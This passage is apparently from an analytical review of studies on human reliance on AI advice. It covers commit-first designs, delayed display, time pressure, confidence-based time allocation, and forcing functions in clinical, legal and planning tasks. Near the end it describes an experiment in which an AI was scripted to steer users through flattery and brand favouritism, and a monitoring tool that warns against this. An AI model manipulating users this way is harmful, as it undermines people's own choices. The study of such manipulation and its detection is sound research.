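People who commit first do not always hold on to their answers. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony. They were members of the public, not lawyers or clinicians. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the testimony. One group judged each case alone and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The other group dealt with the AI's assessment first and gave its own judgment afterwards. The results for the last case were:

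| | Own judgment first | AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgment | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong assessment | 14% | 20% |

People who judged the case before seeing the wrong assessment did much better than those who saw it first, which is strong evidence of anchoring. But once they saw it, their accuracy fell from 66% to 43% and the difference between the groups was no longer significant, so committing to an answer first did little for their final judgment.

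Few people adopted the AI's verdict outright. They could choose only a high, medium or low probability of guilt, so everyone who was neither correct nor in agreement with the AI must have chosen "medium". That was 43% of those who judged first and 46% of the others. When the testimony suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, many people chose an answer in between. Counting only accepted recommendations would miss this effect, which matters wherever users choose from a scale instead of saying yes or no.

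A second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimony gave much the same result. Seeing the AI's wrong assessments before judging moved people's own judgments by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. When people then confirmed or changed the AI's assessments, 31% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others. Correct assessments had improved people's own judgments in the first experiment but had no significant benefit in the second.

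Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the people it rates as high-risk reoffend. This suggests that officials rarely question the system, but some of the assessments they agreed with were right. After seeing how easily wrong advice spoiled good judgments, Agudo and colleagues proposed that the person should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle any disagreement.

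### Physicians and a language model

The radiologists received only flags and confidence levels. With a language model, doctors can also read the reasons for a recommendation and get a response to their own reasoning, which might make them more willing to reconsider. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this on 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two graders scored the answers without knowing who had produced them.

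The system used GPT-4. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw its analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote an analysis using ordinary resources such as medical databases, pasted it into the system along with the case, then revised or kept their answers. The system could also compare the two analyses, point out where they differed, and criticise each proposed diagnosis.

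| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the AI-second group's score on its own first answers, not the score of a separate control group, so some of the later improvement may have come from taking another look at the case. The 3-point advantage of seeing the AI first was not significant (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial had the power to detect only a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, and that difference was significant. However, this result was one of several comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

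Unlike the radiologists, physicians who answered first often improved their answers after seeing the AI's. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The procedure probably helped, because they spent about ten minutes on each case, whereas the radiologists spent two or three minutes on an image with 33 questions. The system also showed the physicians the disagreements and gave reasons. And a physician can add a diagnosis to a list without giving up her own, while a radiologist has to admit a mistake to change a "no" to a "yes". Clinicians' anchoring on their own first answers therefore seems to depend heavily on what happens after they give them.

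The trial cannot show whether answering first protects physicians from a bad recommendation, because the researchers did not plant errors and the AI alone scored higher than physicians using ordinary resources. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that did plant errors but did not vary whether physicians answered before seeing the AI's advice. It randomized 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, to receive either ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations or recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations. Average scores were 85% with ordinary advice and 73% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed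 cases was about 28 points. Training in critical evaluation did not prevent this loss, which answering first might have reduced.

Evidence from routine care is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without chatbot assistance and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written. But comparing notes across all consultations can't show what physicians do when a particular suggestion is wrong.

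### When the first answer influences the AI

Everett and colleagues found that the language model could anchor on the answers that physicians in the AI-second group pasted in, a problem that does not arise with an image classifier. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently. The AI-second group may therefore have scored lower partly because it received less independent advice, rather than because its members resisted good advice.

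Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect with 61 published cases and eight language models in 21 configurations. When given a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis an average of 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning that contained the correct diagnosis raised the average rate by 20.4 points, although some of that gain came from repeating what the clinician had written. Models also repeated harmful next steps. GPT-4o included 78% of the suggestions that expert raters judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting included 11%.

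People influence human advisers in the same way. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that thinking a question through first makes people more likely to mention their own conclusion when they ask for advice. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), they found that people who do this gain less from averaging their opinion with the adviser's, because the two opinions now share some errors.

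An interface can keep the clinician's and the AI's judgments independent by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and by hiding the result until the clinician has committed to that answer. The two judgments can then be compared. If a clinician has to describe her thinking to the model, she can also state her uncertainty, which Lopez and colleagues found recovered accuracy lost to misleading reasoning.

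### When each error costs more

Whether to encourage users to hold on to their first answers depends on who is usually right when they disagree with the AI. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the user's accuracy, and *d* the share of questions on which they disagree. The questions that only the AI gets right and those that only the user gets right add up to *d*, and the difference between them is *a* − *h*. The AI is therefore right in a share of disagreements equal to

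½ + (*a* − *h*) / 2*d*.

The veterinary radiologists who answered first were right on 90% of findings, and the AI was right on 94%. After their few revisions, the radiologists still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings. The formula, which is not in the paper, implies that the AI was right in about 68% of these remaining disagreements, or between 63% and 74% allowing for rounding. By keeping their own answers, the radiologists made about two errors for every one they avoided. That would be worthwhile only if the errors they avoided were more than twice as harmful as the ones they made.

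Overreliance is the larger problem when users are about as accurate as the AI, or when the AI fails on cases they could have solved. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much early advice can displace good judgment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the AI was less reliable than it had first appeared. Having users commit to an answer first can help most in such conditions, provided they do not then abandon it as Agudo's participants did.

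Underreliance becomes the larger problem as the AI grows more accurate than its users, unless they can tell when to accept its answer over their own. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed data on melanoma diagnosis and found that clinicians with AI support did better than clinicians alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. Making such clinicians more attached to their first answers would probably widen the gap between them and the AI. Users have good reason to trust their own judgment on tasks like those in a coding benchmark the paper cites, where the AI alone solved under 1%, people alone 19%, and the two together 31%.

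Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed disease and a false alarm, but clinicians do not. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a different remedy, withholding some of the AI's predictions, which reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more conditions. In Fogliato's study, by contrast, when the AI was right, radiologists who answered first missed slightly fewer real findings but reported more that weren't there, though both differences could be due to chance. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms for a life-threatening finding that a second look can rule out. It should be more reluctant where treating an absent condition is dangerous. For such findings, radiologists who answered first raised false alarms 9% of the time, compared with 7% for those who saw the AI's output from the start and 4% for the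 AI alone.

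## Delayed answers and decisions under time pressure

A delayed display makes users wait for the AI's recommendation, but they may not use that time to think about the case. Unlike a design that asks them to answer first, it doesn't require them to produce anything. Both designs take time, so their value depends on how people use the extra seconds and on what happens when there are none to spare.

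### What people do while they wait

Software designers usually try to keep response times short, but Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, doubted that this makes sense for an algorithm that helps someone decide whether a prisoner should get parole. In a series of online experiments, they found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. The usual explanation is that people form their own hypothesis before the answer arrives, which is also the reasoning behind the 30-second wait in the meal-planning experiment.

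A delay might also reduce reliance by making the algorithm seem less accurate. Efendić and colleagues (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions*, found that people think prediction is hard for humans and easy for algorithms. They therefore take slowness as a sign of care in a human forecaster, but don't rate an algorithm's prediction more highly for its apparent effort. According to the summary in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people judge slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and rely on them less. A delay that worked this way would lower trust in right and wrong answers alike, replacing overreliance with underreliance. It could also produce Park's result if users had initially overrated the algorithm.

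Delays may also increase trust in the AI. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports a concern that people who take a long response time as a sign of quality will trust slow systems too much. Hiding the case during the wait could separate these explanations. If a delay helps because people think about the case, it should not help when they can't see the case.

### More time with the answer on screen

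Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, showed the AI's answer immediately and varied how long people had to consider it. They treated anchoring as a problem of limited resources, in which people start from the AI's answer and stop adjusting too early because adjusting takes effort.

Their model describes a person who combines the evidence, the AI's prediction and her prior belief by multiplying odds:

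posterior odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

A perfectly rational person has all three exponents equal to 1, and an anchored person has β above 1. Suppose passing and failing a class are equally likely before a student's record is considered, the record makes failing four times as likely as passing, and an AI that is right 75% of the time predicts a pass. That prediction is three times as likely for a student who will pass as for one who will fail. The rational odds of passing are ¼ × 3 = ¾, so a rational person should still predict a fail. For an anchored person with β = 2, the odds are ¼ × 3² = 2¼, so she predicts a pass.

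In the first experiment, 47 crowd workers made this kind of prediction from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases with feedback, they judged 36 cases with the AI's prediction on screen, in blocks that fixed the time per case at 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction of medium difficulty to create an error that participants knew enough to catch. Overreliance, the share of these reversed predictions that participants accepted, fell from 52% at 10 seconds to 33% at 25. The trend was statistically significant but imprecisely estimated, at between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

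On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on seven of these cases. Even if every disagreement had been about one of these errors, participants would still have accepted about 60% of the AI's wrong answers. Extra time helped participants catch the mistakes they were equipped to recognize, but it made no visible difference on the others.

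Some of this overreliance may have come from an overstated accuracy figure rather than from anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it was, but it was right on only 58% of the test cases. In the example above, an unbiased person who believed the 85% figure would calculate the odds of passing as about 1.4 and follow the AI. They overstated the accuracy deliberately to induce anchoring, and they point out that real systems also do worse when conditions change after training.

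### Giving the doubtful cases more time

Even if more time helps people reject wrong answers, organisations can rarely give every case plenty of it. Rastogi and colleagues describe fraud-monitoring software that flags more invoices than the experts can examine at length. They propose dividing a fixed amount of time among cases according to how confident the AI is.

Take a reviewer with 30 invoices and seven and a half minutes, an average of 15 seconds each. The software estimates its probability of being right on each invoice and sorts the invoices into a high-confidence group of 20 and a low-confidence group of 10. The reviewer spends a fixed minimum, say 10 seconds, on each high-confidence invoice, which uses 200 of her 450 seconds. The remaining 250 seconds go to the low-confidence group, at 25 seconds each. In general, if *q* is the share of low-confidence cases, the longer time is whatever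 satisfies

*q* × *t*_max + (1 − *q*) × *t*_min = total time / number of cases.

Rastogi and colleagues proved that this split is optimal if extra time never lowers the team's accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. The second condition holds, for example, when a reviewer given more time ends up rejecting good advice.

The rule fails when the software is confident about its mistakes. Suppose there are six errors among the 30 invoices, and that the reviewer catches 48% of errors in 10 seconds and 67% in 25, as participants did with the reversed predictions. Interpolating gives about 54% at 15 seconds. The expected number of errors she catches then depends on where the errors are:

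| Errors in low-confidence group | Errors in high-confidence group | Caught with 15 seconds each | Caught with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

In the middle row, both groups have the same error rate, so the confidence estimate doesn't help locate errors and the rule has no benefit. In the last row, the rule directs the reviewer's attention away from the errors. The rule helps only if the error rate is higher in the low-confidence group than in the high-confidence group, though the estimate can be inexact. A model's estimates can stop separating the invoices this way on cases unlike its training data, where the model also makes more mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the minimum above zero, so that someone looks at every case.

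Even in the favourable row, the improvement is only half an error in six, and the second experiment's results were similarly modest. It compared the rule, which set times of 10 and 25 seconds, with giving every case the same time and with assigning the two times at random. Overall accuracy was roughly the same under all the policies. The rule did help people reject the AI's answer when the AI was both wrong and unsure, provided the interface also told them how confident the AI was. A designer could argue that much of this benefit came from the confidence message and rather little from the timing.

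### Commit-first against the clock

Rastogi's participants had to stay on a case until the time ran out, whereas doctors in an emergency room have to decide quickly. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a commit-first design still works when people are hurrying.

In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, participants played doctors treating a queue of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules for choosing medicines based on them. Two medicines could be correct, and participants scored a full point for the better one and half a point for the other. The AI recommended the better medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 70%. The researchers counted participants as overrelying when they gave the AI's answer and it was wrong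 or second-best, so the measure includes some answers that earned half a point.

In the main experiment, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half worked with no timer on the screen. The other half saw one clock for the whole shift and another that suggested 60 seconds per alien, turned red at zero and then counted into negative numbers. In the commit-first condition, participants got a further 20 seconds to revise after seeing the AI's answer. Nothing happened to people who ran over. The results, with accuracy as a share of the maximum score, were:

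| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy, timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per alien, no timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per alien, timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Overreliance, no timer | – | 41% | 36% |
| Overreliance, timer | – | 59% | 44% |

Without a timer, the two ways of giving advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With a timer, people who were immediately shown the AI's answer overrelied significantly more than without one, and 15 points more than people who answered first. So answering first still worked under this deadline, at least as a check on overreliance. It is less clear whether the deadline made answering first more useful. Overreliance rose by 18 points when people saw the AI's answer immediately and by 8 points when they answered first, but a rough calculation from the published standard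 errors puts the uncertainty on that 10-point difference at 8 or 9 points.

Reducing overreliance again did not noticeably improve decisions. One reason is that accepting the second-best medicine counted as overreliance but lost only half a point. It also saved the trouble of looking for a better one, so someone in a hurry might reasonably accept it.

Commit-first also took 14 seconds longer per alien under the timer, which accuracy figures don't show. At the average speeds in the table, a participant would treat about 29 aliens in a shift with immediate display and 22 with commit-first. The first would earn about 22 points and lose 8 to mistakes, and the second would earn about 17 and lose 5. If untreated patients count as zero, commit-first is better only when a mistake does more than about twice as much harm as a correct treatment does good. This threshold is crude, since the two-point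 difference in accuracy could be chance. But under a deadline, the benefits of a forcing function have to outweigh the harm from cases nobody reached as well as from good advice people rejected.

The timer lowered accuracy by 15 points for people without AI advice, but by only about 3 points for people with it. Advice therefore helped most when time was short, which was also when people were worst at checking it.

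An earlier experiment by the same group, with 159 people, suggests that habits formed under pressure persist. Each participant worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the timer. Participants who started without the timer slowed down little when it was removed for the third shift. They seemed to have learned to work quickly and seen no reason to stop. The timer did not significantly raise overreliance on advice shown immediately (51% without, 56% with), perhaps because participants still hurried in untimed shifts that followed timed ones.

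### Which part of the decision is rushed

When people must answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, a deadline can limit the time they have to form an initial answer or the time they have to consider the suggestion. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, tested these limits separately on a spatial reasoning task and a count estimation task. Limiting the time for the initial answer had no consistent effect on reliance, and the effect depended on the task. Limiting the time to consider the suggestion usually made people follow the AI less. Participants generally tended to keep their initial answers and needed time to be persuaded to change them.

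If people in a hurry keep whatever answer they already have, whether it is one the AI has shown them or one they have committed to themselves, that would explain both this result and Swaroop's seemingly opposite finding that time pressure increases reliance. On this reading, a rushed commit-first design has much the same effect as having no AI, as it did for the veterinary radiologists who hardly ever revised their answers. It protects people from bad advice but also keeps them from using good advice. The 20 seconds that Swaroop's participants had to revise their answer to a logic puzzle may have been enough to avoid this, because the AI's explanation named a single intermediate symptom that they could check against the rules.

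Evidence from pathology suggests that people rely more on AI advice under time pressure, as they do with advice in general. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) compared 280 estimates made under time pressure with 280 made without it. The average weight on the AI's advice was 0.55 with time pressure and 0.49 without it, while confidence hardly changed. These averages do not separate good advice from bad, so the extra reliance could have helped or hurt.

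### Fitting the assistance to the person

Individual results also differed widely from the average. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants at the median overreliance rate into overreliers and non-overreliers. Overreliers worked faster, and someone who overrelied in the first half of the session usually did so in the second. Only the non-overreliers scored higher than both unaided people and the AI alone. That comparison is partly circular, because people who reject bad advice will naturally score well. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers classified people by the first half of the session and measured accuracy in the second.

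Another group of participants received a random mixture of immediate display, commit-first and no advice. Among the overreliers in this group, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% under the timer. The others were about equally accurate either way and faster with immediate display. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests reserving the forcing step for overreliers.

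To tailor assistance to people who overrely on AI, a system must first identify them. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used probe questions that the AI deliberately answered incorrectly. Two probes were enough to classify people by overreliance with 92% accuracy, and easy probes worked better than hard ones. Personality questions added nothing useful. Overreliers scored lower on need for cognition in the first experiment, with 147 people, but not significantly lower in the second, with 526.

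In the second experiment, participants answered two probes in about the first six minutes and then received one of four kinds of help, all under the timer. One policy, designed for overreliers, showed the AI's answer when the AI was certain and withheld it otherwise. Another, designed for everyone else, showed the AI's answer immediately in nearly all cases. Some people got the policy meant for their group and some got the one meant for the other group. The remaining participants always saw the answer immediately or got a random mixture. Arranged by what people saw, the results were:

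| | Overreliers: accuracy relative to the AI | Overreliers: seconds | Others: accuracy relative to the AI | Others: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold uncertain advice | +3 points | 33 | +8 points | 40 |
| Show nearly all advice | −3 points | 38 | +5 points | 51 |
| Always show immediately | −3 points | 31 | +9 points | 44 |
| Random mixture | −10 points | 39 | +9 points | 49 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the policy designed for them than with any other. The other participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between policies. Matching the policy to the person gave no significant improvement across all participants.

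The table suggests a simpler conclusion than the one Swaroop and colleagues drew about personalising. Withholding uncertain advice from everybody would have given overreliers their best result, and the others a result at least as good as under their own policy, about 11 seconds faster per puzzle. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing when the AI is wrong. The experiment had that knowledge built in, because the researchers assumed the AI was uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. A real system would face the same difficulty as Rastogi's allocation rule. The best policy for overreliers also had no commit-first step, and simply withheld the AI's advice when it was likely to mislead them.

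Early experience also changed how people used advice. In the first experiment, careful participants who spent ten minutes with a random mixture learned to verify the AI's suggestions, and later accepted 22% of the wrong ones. In the second, careful participants who moved to their own policy after two probes accepted 41% of the wrong suggestions. A system that adapts too soon may interrupt the practice that teaches people to verify suggestions and so makes adapting unnecessary.

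### How far these deadlines are from combat

Swaroop's participants could ignore the clock, had every relevant fact on the screen, and risked at most a $3 bonus. A soldier deciding whether to strike may have partial or false information and a time limit set by a moving target or an incoming attack, and a mistake can kill people. Swaroop and colleagues were unsure whether their results would hold for experts under pressure. They also suspected that unfamiliar logic puzzles make people think deliberately anyway, so a forcing step would add less deliberation than it would in routine work.

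The length of the deadline matters even before the stakes are considered. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave participants, acting as drone operators, either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch an attack. The 14 seconds that commit-first added per alien would use up nearly all of the longer limit and exceed the shorter one. With deadlines this short, a forcing step has to come earlier, while there is still time to think. Someone has to judge whether there is any such time, and a US Navy method provides an explicit test for this.

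## Making users criticise, complete or justify the AI's answer

Delayed display and commit-first designs control when people see an AI's answer. Designers can also give people a task once they see the answer, such as completing a partial explanation, criticising the AI's plan or writing down why they accept its recommendation. These tasks are meant to expose mistakes, but people can often do them without checking anything.

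### Partial explanations

A partial explanation shows part of the AI's solution and leaves the user to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested this on 264 people who solved shortest-path problems and 210 who corrected texts. People who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the whole solution.

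This is poor evidence that filling in the gaps made people think. A partial explanation demands more effort than a full one, but it also contains more information than none. If the information helped and the effort did nothing, the three groups would still rank in this order. To isolate the effect of effort, an experiment would have to give everyone the same information, for instance by showing everyone the full solution but making only some people reconstruct part of it first.

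Partial explanations might still suit people who need to maintain their own skills. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on explanations that omit something or contrast the AI's choice with a plausible alternative. They report that these explanations have sometimes helped people learn without making their immediate decisions worse.

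### The cost of checking

The full solution required the least effort from people and reduced overreliance the most, as one would expect if overreliance depends on how hard an answer is to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they gain from being right. They ran the five studies with 731 participants mentioned at the start.

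*AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an experiment in which participants had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and explained its answer. The hardest explanation to use was a list of turn-by-turn directions. An easier one highlighted the AI's route in red on the maze. In the two easiest, the red line either stopped where the route ran into a wall or turned blue beyond that point, so participants could see a wrong answer almost at once.

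In the first study, with 340 people, explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones. An easy maze takes little effort to solve, so an explanation saves the user almost no work. On a hard maze, a user without an explanation has to work hard to check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, while a user with a highlighted route only has to check whether it crosses a wall. Turn-by-turn directions, however, did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, and overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow.

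The other studies varied or measured the benefits. In one, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. In another, 76 people completed a procedure that measures how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort. They valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand, and also when the mazes were harder.

A simple formula, which is not in the paper, captures the main idea. Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to the user, the AI is right with probability *p*, and checking raises the chance of a right final answer to *q* at an effort cost of *c*. Checking is worthwhile when

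(*q* − *p*) × *B* > *c*.

Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to the user, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking its answers raises the user's accuracy to 92%. Checking then gains the user an average of 12 cents per answer. If the user would give up 20 cents to avoid the effort, accepting the answer unchecked is the sensible choice. An explanation that halves the effort would make checking worthwhile, and so would doubling the reward. But if the AI is right 95% of the time and checking raises accuracy only to 98%, the gain is 3 cents, and even both changes together are not enough. On this account, users should accept a larger share of the AI's wrong answers as AI systems improve, even if they are as willing to make an effort as before.

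The meal-planning experiment fits this account less well than Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. They cite it as a case where checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, but participants needed only a few seconds to check. If the account is right, participants must have cared very little about being correct. That is possible, since only the best performer in each batch earned a bonus, but anchoring on the AI's suggestion would also explain the result.

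The account is also hard to prove wrong after the fact. Nobody observes mental effort directly, so whenever people fail to check, one can say that checking must not have seemed worth the effort. The maze studies avoid this problem because the researchers predicted the effects of difficulty, format and payment before testing them. They show that overreliance responds to incentives, but not that incentives explain all of it.

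### Questioning an AI's plan

Mazes have a single right answer, but language models more often produce a long piece of text, and many now show the user a plan of the steps they will take to write it. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about that plan would help people find mistakes in it. In their study, 214 people in the UK and the US each spent about an hour reviewing an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes.

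Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which the researchers had produced in advance with GPT-4o. Two tasks had no planted error. In the others, the plan contained a wrong step, lacked an essential step or included irrelevant ones, and the draft repeated the fault. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, completed a forcing step, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted people as overrelying if their feedback accepted the flawed work. The groups differed only in the forcing step:

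| Group | Participants | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step of the plan and identify what the AI assumed in proposing it |
| What-if | 50 | Name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Assumptions, then what-if |

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was statistically significant, and the published effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. However, neither question differed significantly from the control, so the result shows only that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question. The test also treated each person's three responses to flawed work as if they came from different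 people, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to have coded mistakes as correct answers. It reports accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both questions, 52% for the control and 58% for what-if, which reverses the order in the main results. It also reports higher accuracy on the flawed tasks, where the main results show lower accuracy. If so, these percentages are error rates, and the assumptions question may have worked better than the control, since the odds of a mistake were 55% lower. But a direct comparison of those two groups, corrected for the number of comparisons, was not significant, so a benefit over having no forcing step remains unproven.

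Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People rated the assumptions question as the least mentally demanding of the three forcing steps, though only the difference from the combined version was significant. They found the combination more helpful than either question alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Here again, people's impressions of a forcing step were a poor guide to its effect on their mistakes.

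Ghosh and colleagues measured trust mainly by the two readiness ratings, and treated a changed rating as a sign that the person had changed how much she trusted the AI's work. People changed their ratings most often after the assumptions question, significantly more often than in the control or what-if groups, but these differences were no longer significant after statistical adjustment. A change in either direction counted, so the measure could not distinguish someone who had just found the error from someone who had rightly doubted a draft and lost that doubt because of the exercise.

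The two questions may have had different effects because they directed people's attention to different parts of the plan. Someone looking for the most critical step can't choose one that is missing and is unlikely to choose one that is irrelevant, so for two of the three planted errors, the what-if question probably directed people to a sound part of the plan. The assumptions question let people examine any step, and on average they examined several, although the software required only one. For each step, it also offered multiple-choice answers written by GPT-4o, including a distractor. These gave people a list of things the AI might have taken for granted, which they could compare with the task. This made checking easier as well as compulsory, so some of the benefit may have come from the information in the options.

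Another 12 people tried both questions and were interviewed. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin judging it. When the software asked about assumptions, this participant went back to a step in the plan and saw that the AI had assumed it had information that was missing from the source material. Participants often returned to the source while answering either question, including some who had barely looked at it before. Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. The one who preferred neither said the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

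But several participants said the assumptions question helped them make sense of the plan or see how the AI had reached it. Working out why a step is there can expose a bad reason for it. Users may also come up with a good reason that the AI never had, which can make a poor plan look better thought out than it is.

### When thinking harder does not reveal the error

All of these tasks had an answer that a careful person could find. The psychiatric violence-risk decisions in the study mentioned earlier (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*) did not clearly have one. *AI Watchdog* cites this study as a case where forcing failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations.

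One reason may be that the answer is easier to check in some tasks than in others. A person who doubts that a plate of rice and chicken is low in carbohydrates can look at the photograph, but nobody can look up whether a patient will become violent. Checking a prediction of violence hardly raises the chance of a right answer, so *q* is close to *p* in the formula and checking gains little, however little effort it takes.

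Bias is also harder to spot than an ordinary mistake. Suppose an AI rates patients from one group as slightly more dangerous than other patients with the same history. Each recommendation may look reasonable, and a user who thinks hard about a single patient can't see the pattern, which appears only across many cases. If she holds the same stereotype, her own judgment won't help her notice it either. The remedy would be to audit many decisions rather than make users pause before each one.

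This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the forcing steps failed most clearly for people who dislike effortful thinking. If the bias had been impossible to detect, the steps should have failed equally for everyone. Some participants may have had what they needed to resist the AI's recommendation but not used it.

### When a demand for reasons produces checking

Forced justification has the least direct evidence of any form of forcing. Ghosh and colleagues credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that overreliance falls when users must consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong, but none of the forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 experiment required users to give a reason.

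*AI Watchdog* comes closer to a direct test. It describes a browser tool that monitors a conversation with an AI and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or favouritism toward a brand. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI scripted to steer them toward particular choices. Without the tool, people went along with the steering 71.7% of the time. An immediate warning reduced this to 53.7%. When the same warning also required a written reply, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two rates.

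With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from writing a reply, and it does not establish that replying did harm. It is some evidence against assuming that a warning works better when people have to respond to it. The researchers suggested that writing a reply may compete for the attention people need to examine the message. They also suggested that forced introspection can turn into rationalization, in which people look for reasons to do what they already intended to do. They raised this second possibility because people who had to write replies never flagged the AI's brand favouritism and followed its brand recommendations more than any other group. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not measure attention or deliberation, or test whether the brand result was more than chance.

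The cost-of-checking account makes rationalization easier to predict. Let *w* be the effort of producing an acceptable reason without checking and *v* the effort of producing one after checking, when the user can simply report what she found. Someone who relies on the AI now pays *w*, and someone who checks pays *c* + *v*. Checking is worthwhile when

(*q* − *p*) × *B* > *c* − (*w* − *v*).

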